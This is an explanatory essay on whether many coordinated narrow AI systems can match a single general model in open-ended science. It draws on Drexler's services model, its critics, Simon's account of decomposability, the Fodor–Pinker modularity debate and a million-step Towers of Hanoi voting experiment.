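# Can coordinated narrow AI systems match one general model on open-ended science and long unstructured work?

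## The question and the dispute behind it

Until about 2020, nearly every useful artificial-intelligence (AI) system did one kind of thing, such as translating text or playing chess, and improving a translation program didn't help anyone build a better chess program. Today's best-known systems can each translate a letter, write code and summarise a paper on soil bacteria. Researchers disagree about how much this breadth matters for the hardest work. Some hold that open-ended science, and long jobs with only loose instructions, need a single broadly capable model. Others hold that many narrow systems could do the same work if something coordinated them well, much as a company does things that none of its employees could do alone.

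### Models, agents and specialists

Most of today's broad systems are language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by adjusting those numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which developers use to adapt a model to a subject such as law or a style such as brevity. The *context* is the text that a running copy of the model, called an *instance*, can take into account at one moment, including the request, any documents and its own earlier output. The context is limited in size, and the instance can't use information outside it unless the model learned that information in training.

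An *agent* is a model running in a loop. The model produces an action, and an ordinary program carries it out and adds the result to the model's context. This repeats until the job is finished or the budget runs out. Agents act through *tools*, such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs code. A single-agent system is one instance of a model working in one continuous loop, with or without tools. A multi-agent system has several instances that divide a task and exchange messages or files. *Decomposition* is splitting a task into parts that can proceed separately, and a *handoff* is passing work from one agent to another through a message, summary or file. The *coordinator* divides the task, assigns the parts, judges the results and joins them. It can be a model, a fixed program, a market or a person.

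A *general model* is one trained model that performs well across many unrelated kinds of task, including kinds it was not specifically trained on. A *narrow specialist* is a model or program that is competent in one domain or function and fails outside it. Many systems that look like teams of specialists contain no narrow specialists. Suppose a programmer starts two copies of a language model, tells one that it is a chemist and the other that it is a statistician, and has them work on a problem together. These *role-prompted copies* both keep the full ability of the original model, so the "chemist" would also do the statistics well if asked.

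So two questions need separate answers: how broad each component is, and how many components there are.

| | One component | Many components |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A translation program of the 2010s | A self-driving car with separate modules for perception, planning and steering |
| **General** | A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude working alone | A research assistant that runs several copies of one language model in parallel and merges what they find |

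The dispute is about whether many narrow AI systems can match one general model. Most experiments, however, compare one general agent with several copies of it, so they vary the number of agents but not how general each one is. If the copies do better, that is no evidence that a team of narrow specialists would have done better too.

The answer also depends on the kind of work. Few people doubt that specialists can divide up a job whose parts are clear, such as measuring the hardness of forty metal samples and tabulating the results. An *open-ended task* is one whose subproblems, relevant knowledge and standard of success are not known at the start, such as finding out why a new alloy cracks when the accepted theory predicts it won't. *Unstructured work* is long work with vague goals, a changing situation and no easy way to check each step, such as running a struggling laboratory for a year.

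### Three versions of the claim

People who say that such work needs a general model may mean any of three things, and it is easy to slide between them.

The strongest version of the claim is that narrow specialists can never match a general model on these tasks, however many there are and however well they are coordinated. No experiment could establish this, so it needs an argument from the nature of the tasks. That argument has to address the obvious objection that one specialist could specialise in building new specialists. The collection could then grow to cover any task, at least in principle, so the claim holds only if no narrow system can build a specialist for an unfamiliar problem.

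A more moderate version is that specialists can match a general model, but only with more resources or years later. Those resources should include the labour of building and maintaining the specialists and the overhead of coordinating them, as well as computation. A fair test uses *matched compute*, meaning that both systems may use the same amount of computation. If a team beats a single agent after using ten times as much computation, the single agent might have done as well with the same amount.

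The weakest version is only that coordinated specialists do not match general models with today's methods. Experiments can settle this, but only for the models and forms of coordination tested, and the results quickly go out of date. Even if the strongest version is false, the other two could still be true.

### The services model

The most detailed case for many bounded systems comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", or the *services model*, in place of the picture, then common in writing about AI risk, of advanced AI as a single agent pursuing its own goals. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text, finding the objects in an image or proposing a design for a part, and then stops. Some services coordinate other services, and others develop new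 ones. The collection is comprehensive because a development service builds a new service whenever the existing ones don't cover a task. The collection as a whole is then generally intelligent, although no single service needs to be.

Drexler expected the components to stay separate partly because of how learning works. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations depend on one another very little, so people learn them in parallel, and he expected the same to suit machines. He also doubted that anyone could train a truly general system *end to end*, which means adjusting the whole system at once against its final results instead of building and testing the parts. He questioned what inputs such a system would take, and what would count as a good result, if it had to converse, drive a car and do AI research. Researchers had struggled to get useful *transfer*,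 meaning improvement on one kind of task from training on others, even among similar video games. Drexler also argued that combining everything in one system doesn't remove the structure of the work, because the system must reproduce that structure internally, where nobody can see it.

Some of his examples support breadth more than narrowness. He notes that a car that learns only from roads will seldom meet a child running after a ball, though such children are common on playgrounds. His remedy is to give the car access to a separate model of human behaviour that has learned from many settings. His standard example of a safe service is a translator that draws on deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. A service in this sense has a narrow job but may know a great deal, so a role-prompted copy of a general model, given one bounded assignment, would qualify. The services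 model could therefore be right about how people will organise AI and about the safety of bounded jobs, even if narrow specialists are not enough for science.

Drexler also proposed a mechanism for finding the right service. Deep-learning systems routinely turn an image, a sentence or a product into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that similar things get similar vectors. Do this for a task, giving a vector q, and for every available service, giving a vector k for each, and a short calculation scores the match:

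similarity(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. It is nearly always close to 0 for two random vectors with very many entries, so a score well above 0 indicates a relevant service. Drexler pictures the services as tiles on a surface of possible tasks. A broad service is a large tile, and a bare patch is a service that nobody has built yet.

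The lookup is known to work, since engineers already use it to match shoppers' queries to products in databases of a billion items. But it needs a task that somebody can describe. In an open-ended project, the difficulty is often knowing which tasks to describe, and a better lookup does not help with that.

The report comes closest to the scientific question in its discussion of biomedical research. Drexler lists separate roles, including developing techniques, carrying out experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating resources and managing projects. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of this, or even all of cancer research, as a single task for one generic system to learn, and he sees no clear technical advantage in trying. The list is plausible because human research already divides along these lines. But the people who fill these roles today are all generally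 intelligent, so the division doesn't show whether a narrow system could fill any one of them. A technician, for example, can notice that an assay is giving odd results, suspect the freezer, and ask the person who ordered the assay. Drexler's own aim in this passage was to show that machines could help to cure cancer without anyone first having to define human welfare for them.

Drexler's later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, keeps the bounded tasks but changes the components. It describes AI as a resource, a pool of varied models that people combine into systems and copy into thousands of roles. Large projects run as organisations do. Competing models propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, specialised systems carry out the pieces with fixed budgets, and monitoring leads to revision. Drexler compares this with space flight, where the craft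 reaches the Moon even though no single person understands everything. The arrangement partly addresses the worry about tasks that nobody can describe at the start, because the plans include plans for revising them. But the people who choose the plans are themselves general intelligences, so if a project run this way succeeded, it would show what general intelligence can do with many bounded helpers, not that narrow systems can match a general model without it.

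### The early critics, and a reply from economics

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the model with Drexler several times and remained sceptical of many of its conclusions. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system better than humans at nearly everything. For instance, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

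Ngo had several reasons for doubting that weak services would combine well. He thought that many complex tasks, such as writing an essay about Drexler's ideas, cannot be split into separate parts. People also use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services turn out to need those faculties, it would be cheaper to build them once, in one system, and cheaper still if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as people can, without retraining. It is hard to see why anyone would call such a system a service. Finally, jobs that nobody has done before would need an overseer to combine the services. That overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow a complicated plan over a long time, which would make it similar to the general agent that Drexler hoped to do without. Ngo guessed that Drexler would say the overseer was itself a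 bundle of bounded services. The disagreement would then be about how well such a bundle performs, which could be measured.

Ngo's complaint was about boundaries that people have to specify, or at least understand. He did not deny that a general system has parts, and he and Drexler could agree about a case that Drexler cites, a 2017 translation model in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small "expert" networks out of thousands. The experts came to specialise during training, without anyone assigning them specialities. Drexler took this to show that intelligent systems naturally divide labour, but the boundaries came from training and so were not the kind Ngo objected to. A model of this kind counts as one component, because a single training process shaped all of its parts together and none of the experts could do a recognisable job alone.

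Another safety researcher, Rohin Shah, based his objection on the history of machine learning, in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. Shah argued that deep learning had shown end-to-end approaches to work better than structured ones wherever they are possible. Computer vision had gone that way, then language processing, and robotics seemed to be following. He still expected services to come first, because structured systems tend to need less computation, but he thought a single agent would overtake them at most tasks once somebody could build one. This is the "greater cost or later" version of the claim, except that the specialists start out ahead. It also makes evidence from any one year hard to interpret, because general systems may not yet have reached the fields where specialists lead.

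Drexler's report already outlines an answer. The successes of end-to-end training that Shah had in mind each involved one kind of task. They show that nobody should build a translator from hand-made parts, but not that one network should handle both translation and driving. This was a fair reply in 2019, but foundation models, the broadly trained models behind today's chatbots, have since made it harder to defend.

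Hanson compared the dispute to a question about firms. He said the critics were predicting "lumps", bundles of tasks that would be done much less efficiently if they were split among separate services. Economists have long asked the same thing about companies, and call the question "make versus buy". A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs tight coordination with the firm's central choices, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with an outsider. Without reasons like these, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, which Hanson said is why most scholars today reject Marx and Engels's prediction that a few giant firms would come to dominate an unregulated economy. He suspected the critics of a similar mistake, and also of underestimating, as beginners do, how hard it is to build a large program without structure. Even the best machine-learning systems of the time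 had a lot of internal structure, and he expected systems of wider scope to need much more.

This seems a sensible forecast for most commercial uses of AI, but it is much less clear that it favours specialists in science. Hanson's two reasons for keeping work inside a firm describe open-ended research fairly well, since each step depends closely on the last result and nobody can specify in advance what an outside party should deliver. Someone could accept his whole argument, expect separate services for translation, bookkeeping and image analysis, and still expect one large system to do the research. The analogy with firms is also limited because employees of small firms are as generally intelligent as employees of large ones. The history of firm size is therefore evidence about how much work to combine in one organisation, but it has little bearing on how narrow each worker can be.

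### Patchworks and archipelagos

Six years after Drexler's report, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to the idea of distributed intelligence, this time as a warning, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that can perform any task that humans routinely perform. Their *patchwork hypothesis* is that AGI may first appear in a network of agents none of which is general in that sense. This standard is high enough that a present-day language model can fall short of it and still be a general model in the ordinary sense, competent at a very wide range of tasks but with some obvious gaps.

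Their example is a financial report. Agent A takes on the job and sends Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which is good at parsing documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, computes trends from those figures. Agent A then writes the summary. Together the agents can do financial analysis, which none of them can do alone.

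B, C and D differ in their tools and assignments, but nothing in the story requires them to differ in training. One general agent with a search engine, a document parser and a code interpreter could write the same report. Tomašev and colleagues count differences in tools, and in the program that steers an agent, as sources of specialisation. They also mention, as an advantage of digital agents, that they may all be copies of one base model. The patchwork hypothesis therefore covers both teams of narrow specialists and teams of copies of one model prompted to play different roles. Evidence for teams of copies would confirm the hypothesis without supporting the case for narrow specialists.

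Part of the motivation for the hypothesis was that single agents had uneven skills and could not work for long. According to the paper, most models at the time managed software tasks that take a skilled person less than three hours. That figure is out of date. METR, which makes the measurement, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). Longer endurance in single agents removes one reason for needing a network, but their uneven skills may be a more lasting one.

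The paper's economic argument does not depend on the limits of single agents. A frontier model is a one-size-fits-all product that is too expensive for the great majority of tasks, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough. This demand supports a growing population of cheap specialised agents, along with routers, which send each request to a suitable agent. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a custom specialist might still be slightly cheaper. The density of the network of agents then depends on the cost of getting them to work together, which common communication protocols are lowering.

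The cost argument is persuasive for recurring work but weakest for the tasks on which the two sides disagree. A firm that processes a million invoices a month has good reason to pay for a system that specializes in invoices. A research problem comes up only once, so the cost of a specialist can't be spread over many uses, and a correct answer can be worth far more than the computation costs.

In a later Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) name large multi-agent collectives as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which they informally define as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. This route is a conjecture about what could be gained by combining many AI systems that are already general, whereas the patchwork hypothesis concerns how a network could make up for a lack of generality.

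Daniel Kilov, a philosopher at the Australian National University, doubts that general intelligence needs any unity. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) responds to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who argued in 2025 that real intelligence does "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law, a single compact idea that applies to gravity, electrostatics and acoustics. On their view, a huge collection of separate calculators, each good at one thing, would have many capabilities but no intelligence.

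Kilov replies that human expertise is mostly an assembly of that sort. He describes work that Gick and Holyoak published in 1980, in which participants had to figure out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Participants had first read a story about a general who sends small groups of his army to a fortress along several roads. When the story was part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. When the experimenters told people to use the story as a hint, all of them solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% reached a complete or partial solution in another. Experts also struggle to transfer their skills to other tasks. Neurologists perform poorly on heart cases, radiologists are no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a picture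 book, and chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering a board when the pieces are placed at random. Kilov argues that if we count these people as intelligent, then to be consistent we must also count an "archipelago of experts" as intelligent, meaning millions of specialised modules with no shared principles and only thin connections between them.

This argument has some force as a claim about who deserves the word "intelligent", but whether the archipelago would do science as well as a general model is a separate question. On that question, Kilov concedes that the inverse square law and similar unifications do involve transfer across domains. Such unifications are rare, but they are among the things people most want from open-ended research. Kilov attributes most breakthroughs to volume, because scientists produce many ideas, partly blindly, and keep the few that work. He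 supports this with a finding that a scientist's most influential paper falls at a random place in the sequence of their publications.

If that is right, a very large number of narrow attempts that each take few resources might do as well as insight, provided that something can recognise a good idea in an unfamiliar field. The tumour experiment suggests a similar conclusion. The participants had the knowledge they needed, and most could use it once somebody told them that it applied. Among coordinated narrow systems, the coordinator would have to supply that hint.

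### What follows for safety, and four premises

The answer matters for safety because most present methods for testing and aligning AI assume a single powerful system. If coordination is enough, a network of agents can have dangerous abilities that no test of any one member reveals, and a legal limit on how capable a single model may be would not cover them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want developers to track what coalitions of agents can do and to confine the agents' transactions to controlled markets. The answer also affects whether to build only narrow AI because it is easier to control. Drexler's treatment of biomedical research suggests that this policy would hold back science very little. But if coordination is not enough because weak services combine badly, as Ngo argues, the policy would prevent some scientific advances or at least delay them. Even a milder restriction might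 slow research. Peter McCluskey, an early reader whom Hanson quotes, thought that having people check each subtask would delay a cure for cancer, maybe by hours and maybe by months.

The case for a general model comes down to four premises:

1. **Division.** Some tasks cannot be divided in advance, because the parts become visible only as the work goes on.
2. **Handoffs.** When one agent passes such a task to another, the message leaves out things that the later work needs.
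3. **The coordinator.** Whatever divides the work and joins the results must itself be general.
4. **Breadth.** Broad training gives a model abilities that narrow training lacks, even within the narrow model's own field.

The premises about division and handoffs count against any system with many components, even general ones, since a careless summary would hurt a team of role-prompted copies as well as a team of specialists. The premises about the coordinator and breadth count against using narrow components, however many there are. The case can succeed without all four. If broad training is valuable enough, specialists lose even on a task that divides perfectly, because a general model would do each piece better. If only the coordinator has to be general, the result is a compromise in which one general model directs narrow tools, which would be a good deal less than the defenders of narrow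 systems hoped for. The premise about division is weak by itself, because a team could take on a task that nobody can divide beforehand and redivide it as they went, if nothing got lost in the handoffs.

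## Which tasks resist being divided in advance

The premise about division is that the parts of some tasks can be identified only as the work goes on. Testing it requires an account of what makes something divisible. The most influential account comes from Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and one of the founders of AI research.

### Strong ties inside, weak ties between

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes *nearly decomposable* systems, in which interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. Each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period it depends only on their aggregate behavior. Somebody studying one part can therefore ignore the details inside the others.

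Simon's example is a building whose outside walls insulate perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, then after a few hours those within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is nearly uniform. Simon described this with a table in which the entry r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. If you list the cubicles room by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and every other entry is zero or very small.

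Very few possible tables look like this. Simon thought such systems were common in nature and society anyway, because complex things form much faster from stable parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units, so he loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. If there is a 1% chance of a call while either man is adding a part, Tempus finishes fewer than 50 of every million watches he starts. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora.

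Simon applied the same idea to problem solving, where a partial result can serve as a stable unit if the solver can recognise it as progress. A burglar who blindly tries combinations on a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. The parts are obvious in both safes, but only the clicks let the burglar check each dial separately and finish one before moving on to the next.

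A subject can have a neat structure that nobody knows when the inquiry begins. Suppose an investigator has the readings from every thermometer in the building but no floor plan. The building is still nearly decomposable, but the investigator can't assign one assistant to each room without knowing which cubicles share a room. After some hours of readings, the investigator could group the cubicles by which temperatures had converged. Much of science is plausibly like this, and it is a milder difficulty than a subject with no weak ties at all.

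Simon himself noted that an economy is nearly decomposable by industry, except that household consumption is strongly linked to most other sectors. A research project's working hypothesis may be similarly linked to the rest of the project, since changing it can alter what every other part should be doing. Simon also suggested that if important complex systems lack this layered structure, people may largely fail to notice or understand them. The tidy division of existing science into fields is therefore weak evidence that the remaining problems can be divided, because divisible problems may have been easier to solve. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a later commentary, calls his view of social systems "significantly incomplete" because he never took up the theory of complex adaptive systems, which studies how large-scale patterns arise when many agents keep adjusting to one another.

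### Fodor's case against sealed modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor offered a reason to think that scientific reasoning in particular lacks weak ties. In *Modularity of Mind* (1983), he held that some of the mind consists of modules, specialised mechanisms for tasks such as seeing and parsing sentences. He considered their most important property to be *informational encapsulation*, which means that a module uses only a restricted stock of information, whatever else the person knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Modularity of Mind* quotes him as saying that the data available to perception include "considerably less than the organism may know". This would explain why a visual illusion persists after you learn it is one.

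Fodor thought that deciding what to believe was probably different. He modeled it on how scientists confirm hypotheses, a process he said had two properties.

Confirmation is *isotropic*, meaning that any established fact may turn out to bear on any hypothesis. For example, archaeologists date some cave paintings by the decay of radioactive carbon. If physicists revised their understanding of that decay, the dates would change, and so would the evidence about when people began to make art. A description of either field alone would not lead anyone to expect this connection.

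Confirmation is also *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, meaning that how well a belief is supported depends on how well it fits the whole system of beliefs. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars but sometimes appears to turn back for a few weeks. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre could account for this by adding an extra circle to the planet's path. If the Earth and Mars both orbit the Sun, Mars appears to move backward because the Earth is overtaking it. Both systems account for the observation, so it can't by itself show which is right. The case against the Earth-centred system is that it needs a similar addition for each planet, which one can see only by comparing the two systems as wholes.

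If both claims are right, a sealed module can't do this kind of thinking. It may need any of the information it lacks, and checking a few beliefs at a time won't show how simple or coherent the whole system is. Fodor wrote that cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" on thought and belief, and that this might be because these processes were not modular.

However, a narrow AI specialist can receive messages, so it need not be sealed in Fodor's sense. Suppose a physics specialist sends each new result to every other specialist. An archaeology specialist would then receive the revised decay rate, but it would have to recognise that the revision mattered, and a system that fails outside its own field may be unable to do that. Once somebody has noticed the connection, a dating program can take the decay rate as an input and update every date automatically. Isotropy is therefore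 mainly an obstacle to making a connection for the first time. Routine science uses thousands of connections that people have already made, and narrow systems could use them too.

### The replies

After Fodor's book, some psychologists and philosophers went further and argued that the whole mind consists of specialised parts. Collins, reviewing Fodor's *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), compares the mind on this view to a Swiss army knife, with separate devices for language, recognising faces, detecting cheats and so on. Defenders of the view had to explain how such a mind could think flexibly.

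The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that the mind relies heavily on language to combine information from its different modules. According to his *Author's Response* to critics of an earlier article, the language module builds sentences from the outputs of many conceptual modules. For example, if one module represents the shape of a room and another represents colours, neither can represent the thought that the keys are to the left of the blue wall. A sentence can contain both pieces of information, and other modules can then use it. Teams of language-model agents work in a similar way, since they also combine their results by exchanging text.

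Carruthers claims only that this mechanism gives us some of the flexibility of human thought. It explains how two thoughts can combine once both are active, but not why, out of everything a person knows, those two became active together. An archaeology system and a physics system could easily express the sentence "the decay rate has changed, so the paintings are older than we thought", but something would still have to prompt one of them to form it.

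The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose book *How the Mind Works* was Fodor's main target in 2000, replied more directly in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005). He first denied that his mental "organs" were sealed. Blood and skin are specialised, like the heart and liver, but they interact with the rest of the body across a wide surface. A part can therefore have a narrow function and still exchange a wide range of things with other parts.

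Pinker then objected that Fodor had wrongly likened one person's thinking to science. Scientific inferences come from thousands of people who work over centuries, pool their results and criticise one another, and histories of science leave out most of their mistakes. A single person, working in seconds, might never realise that a metal needn't be solid. Fodor had anticipated this objection and answered that human cognition is very unlikely to have changed radically a few hundred years ago. Pinker called this a non sequitur, because the relevant difference is between one mind and a scientific community, whatever the century.

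Pinker seems right about this, and his point supports the case for coordinated systems. The best example of isotropic reasoning is the work of a group in which no one knows everything. But every member is generally intelligent, so the example doesn't show how narrow the members can be.

Pinker also argued that a computer could be sensitive to a whole system of beliefs without examining them one by one. In a *constraint-satisfaction network*, each node stands for a proposition and has a number showing how likely it is to be true. Links between nodes raise the numbers of propositions that support each other and lower the numbers of those that conflict. You set some starting values and let the effects spread until the network settles into a roughly consistent state. The node for mercury being liquid might activate the node for water being liquid, along with the knowledge that water is liquid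 only at certain temperatures. That would suggest that being solid or liquid isn't an essential property of a metal either. Fodor had dismissed the best-known networks of this type as hopeless because they represent the logical structure of sentences badly. Pinker agreed about those, but pointed to hybrid designs that represent it better.

Pinker's mechanism is a good answer to the claim that no computational process can do such reasoning, but a much weaker defence of dividing the reasoning among specialists, because the network works through dense connections. In Simon's table, the large entries would be spread throughout. A single large neural network is a more natural example of the mechanism than a team of narrow systems exchanging short messages.

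Their last disagreement was about rules of thumb. Fodor considered whether people only approximate these global judgements, using whichever shortcut suits the case, and replied that choosing the shortcut is just as hard. Someone unsure whether to invest in potato futures might follow Jones's advice, but how far to trust Jones depends on everything they know about Jones and the market. Pinker replied that people don't choose reliably. They buy shares because a brother-in-law recommends them, as the dot-com bubble showed. He added that the mind avoids many pointless searches by sorting the world into kinds, so that we predict how a rock will fall from its size and shape without considering whether it has beliefs.

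This is a persuasive account of everyday thought. It is harder to defend for science, because a shortcut that usually ignores distant fields will miss the occasional answer that comes from one. Research can tolerate such misses if other people keep trying other shortcuts. It is much less clear that a fixed collection of narrow systems could tolerate them if all the systems ignored the same things.

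### Writing an essay about a whole idea

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo describes a writing task of only a few thousand words that he couldn't see how to divide among separate services. While writing about Drexler's model, he had to keep an overall impression of it in mind most of the time. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and changed frequently as he wrote.

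One obvious division would have a reading service summarise Drexler's report and pass the summary to a writing service. Suppose that, halfway through a paragraph on bounded tasks, the writing service's objection turns out to depend on whether an overseer counts as a service. The summary doesn't cover this, because nobody knew it would matter. The writing service can query the reading service, but the reading service needs the details of the objection to give a useful answer. That answer may weaken the objection, which changes what the introduction should say and which parts of Drexler's report need a second reading. A third service, for research on AI safety, would also need all this information to assess the revised objection. After a few rounds, each service needs most of the information the others have, and its work depends about as much on theirs as on its own.

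The example rests on only one writer's account of his own thinking, and people do write essays together. Some of the work is also easy to divide. Someone else can check the quotations, and a copy editor can correct the grammar without following the argument. Co-authors can even write separate sections, although this usually goes better after they have agreed on the argument, and by then much of the hardest thinking is done.

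Ngo objected only to boundaries that people must specify or understand, so the example doesn't rule out a system that learns its own divisions, or a team that revises its divisions as the essay develops. But it counts strongly against assigning roles at the start and keeping them fixed.

### A million steps without an error

A task can be extremely long and still divide perfectly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

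In earlier experiments, language models working alone usually solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with up to five or six disks, but almost never with many more. A single wrong move spoils the solution, so a model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time will fail after about 100 moves on average.

Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh instance of a model, along with the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The instance returned one move and the resulting position, which an ordinary program passed on for the next move. For each move, the program collected answers from independent instances until one answer led every other by k votes.

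The arithmetic is simple if there are only two candidate answers. Let p be the chance that any one vote is correct. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and it is less likely than the original by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. Since every winning sequence has a losing partner of this kind, the chance that the vote selects the right move is

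P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99^k to 1, so the chance of an error on each move is 1/(1 + 99^k). Raising the chance of a correct move to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of error per move | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
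| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96,059,602 | 99% |

Raising the necessary lead, k, from 3 to 4 adds only about one vote per move. This lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle needs only slightly more voting per move.

Voting works this well only if the pieces are small. If each instance had to produce 1,000 consecutive moves with the same 99% accuracy per move, only about 1 in 23,000 answers would be entirely correct. Tempus had the same problem with the same numbers, and voting on single moves corresponds to Hora's solution.

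In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model with an error rate of around one in a thousand. They set k to 3, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The run also depended on the errors being mostly independent, since voting can't correct a mistake that nearly every instance makes. A few moves had unusually many errors, and one took 18 rounds to settle. To reduce shared mistakes, the program discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

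Every agent was a copy of the same broadly trained model, so the experiment tests the number of components rather than their narrowness. Still, the pieces were so simple that a narrow system could surely have handled them. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary program of a few lines can solve the whole puzzle. They wanted to know whether error-prone models could *execute* a very long plan, and the models clearly could.

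The researchers needed to have a great deal in place before the first move. They had defined a step as one move and put a complete strategy in every prompt. They knew that the next instance needed only the position of the disks and the previous move, so each handoff lost nothing relevant. Such handoffs are unusual. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model division as a trade-off between the errors that come with a long context and the information lost at each handoff. The researchers could also be confident that the right move would be the most common answer, and the program could tell when two answers were the same.

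That confidence is the hardest condition to carry over to research. The formula favours the right answer only if p is above one half. If 40% of votes are right and the other 60% agree on the same wrong answer, stopping at a lead of one vote selects the right answer 40% of the time, and waiting for a lead of four selects it only about 16% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever answer is most common. If a new alloy cracks when the accepted theory predicts it won't, most instances may well start from that theory, and more votes would make the system more likely to settle on it.

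Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from *insight*, which means producing the ideas, plans and strategies, and they leave insight mostly to future work. In a preliminary system, some agents proposed ways to split a problem, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces. It gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, but people have known how to break multiplication into steps for centuries. The researchers say it is an open question whether some important problems cannot be divided this way, or have divisions that would take too much computation to find.

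### A test for divisibility

These cases suggest that even a long task is a good candidate for a team of narrow specialists if someone knows, before the work starts, what the parts are, what each part must receive from the others and in what form, and how to check each part without waiting for the whole.

| Task | Parts | Interfaces | Check on each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks | One move each | Strategy, position of the disks, previous move | Agreement among votes |
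| Measuring the hardness of forty metal samples | One sample each | A number in agreed units | A repeat measurement |
| Simon's safe without the clicks | One dial each | The chosen setting | None until the door opens |
| Ngo's essay | Unclear until the argument settles | Change as the argument changes | Partial: grammar and quotations, but not the argument |
| Finding out why a new alloy cracks | Mostly unknown | Mostly unknown | Partial: measurements, but not the choice of what to measure |

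How far a task can be divided in advance depends on the experience of the person dividing it. A metallurgist who has seen many cracked alloys may know which ten things to examine first and could divide the early work among ten assistants, while a newcomer given the same alloy could not. This is a reason to distrust lists of "indivisible" tasks, since experience makes some of them routine.

The answers also change during the work. Suppose someone working on the alloy suspects that hydrogen is getting into the metal and making it brittle. Measuring the hydrogen content then becomes a separate job that a narrow specialist could do, with a known input, a number as its output and a standard way to check it. If the measurement shows almost no hydrogen, the team needs a new suspicion and has to ask the three questions again about whatever work follows from it.

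## What human teams of specialists show

Research groups redivide their work in this way all the time. This suggests an objection to the case for a general model. Coordinated specialists already do science, though none is expert in more than a small part of it, so perhaps coordinated narrow AI systems could do it too.

### Why scientists divide the work

In "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher modelled one benefit of dividing the work. Suppose 100 chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and there are two methods, A and B. If they all use A, there is a 65% chance that somebody succeeds. If they split evenly, A has a 60% chance of success and B has a 30% chance. Assuming the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%. The chemists should therefore split, even though they all agree that A is the better method.

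Kitcher pointed out that ambition can produce this split. If all 100 chemists use A, each has a 0.65% chance of being the one who succeeds. If a chemist working alone on B would have a 1% chance, anyone who wants the credit has a reason to switch.

This only works if chemists can switch methods. Kitcher's workers have the same abilities and differ only in which method they are trying. A narrow system that knows only method A can't move to B when too many others are working on A. Kitcher's model is a good argument for making many varied attempts, but copies of one general AI model could make those too.

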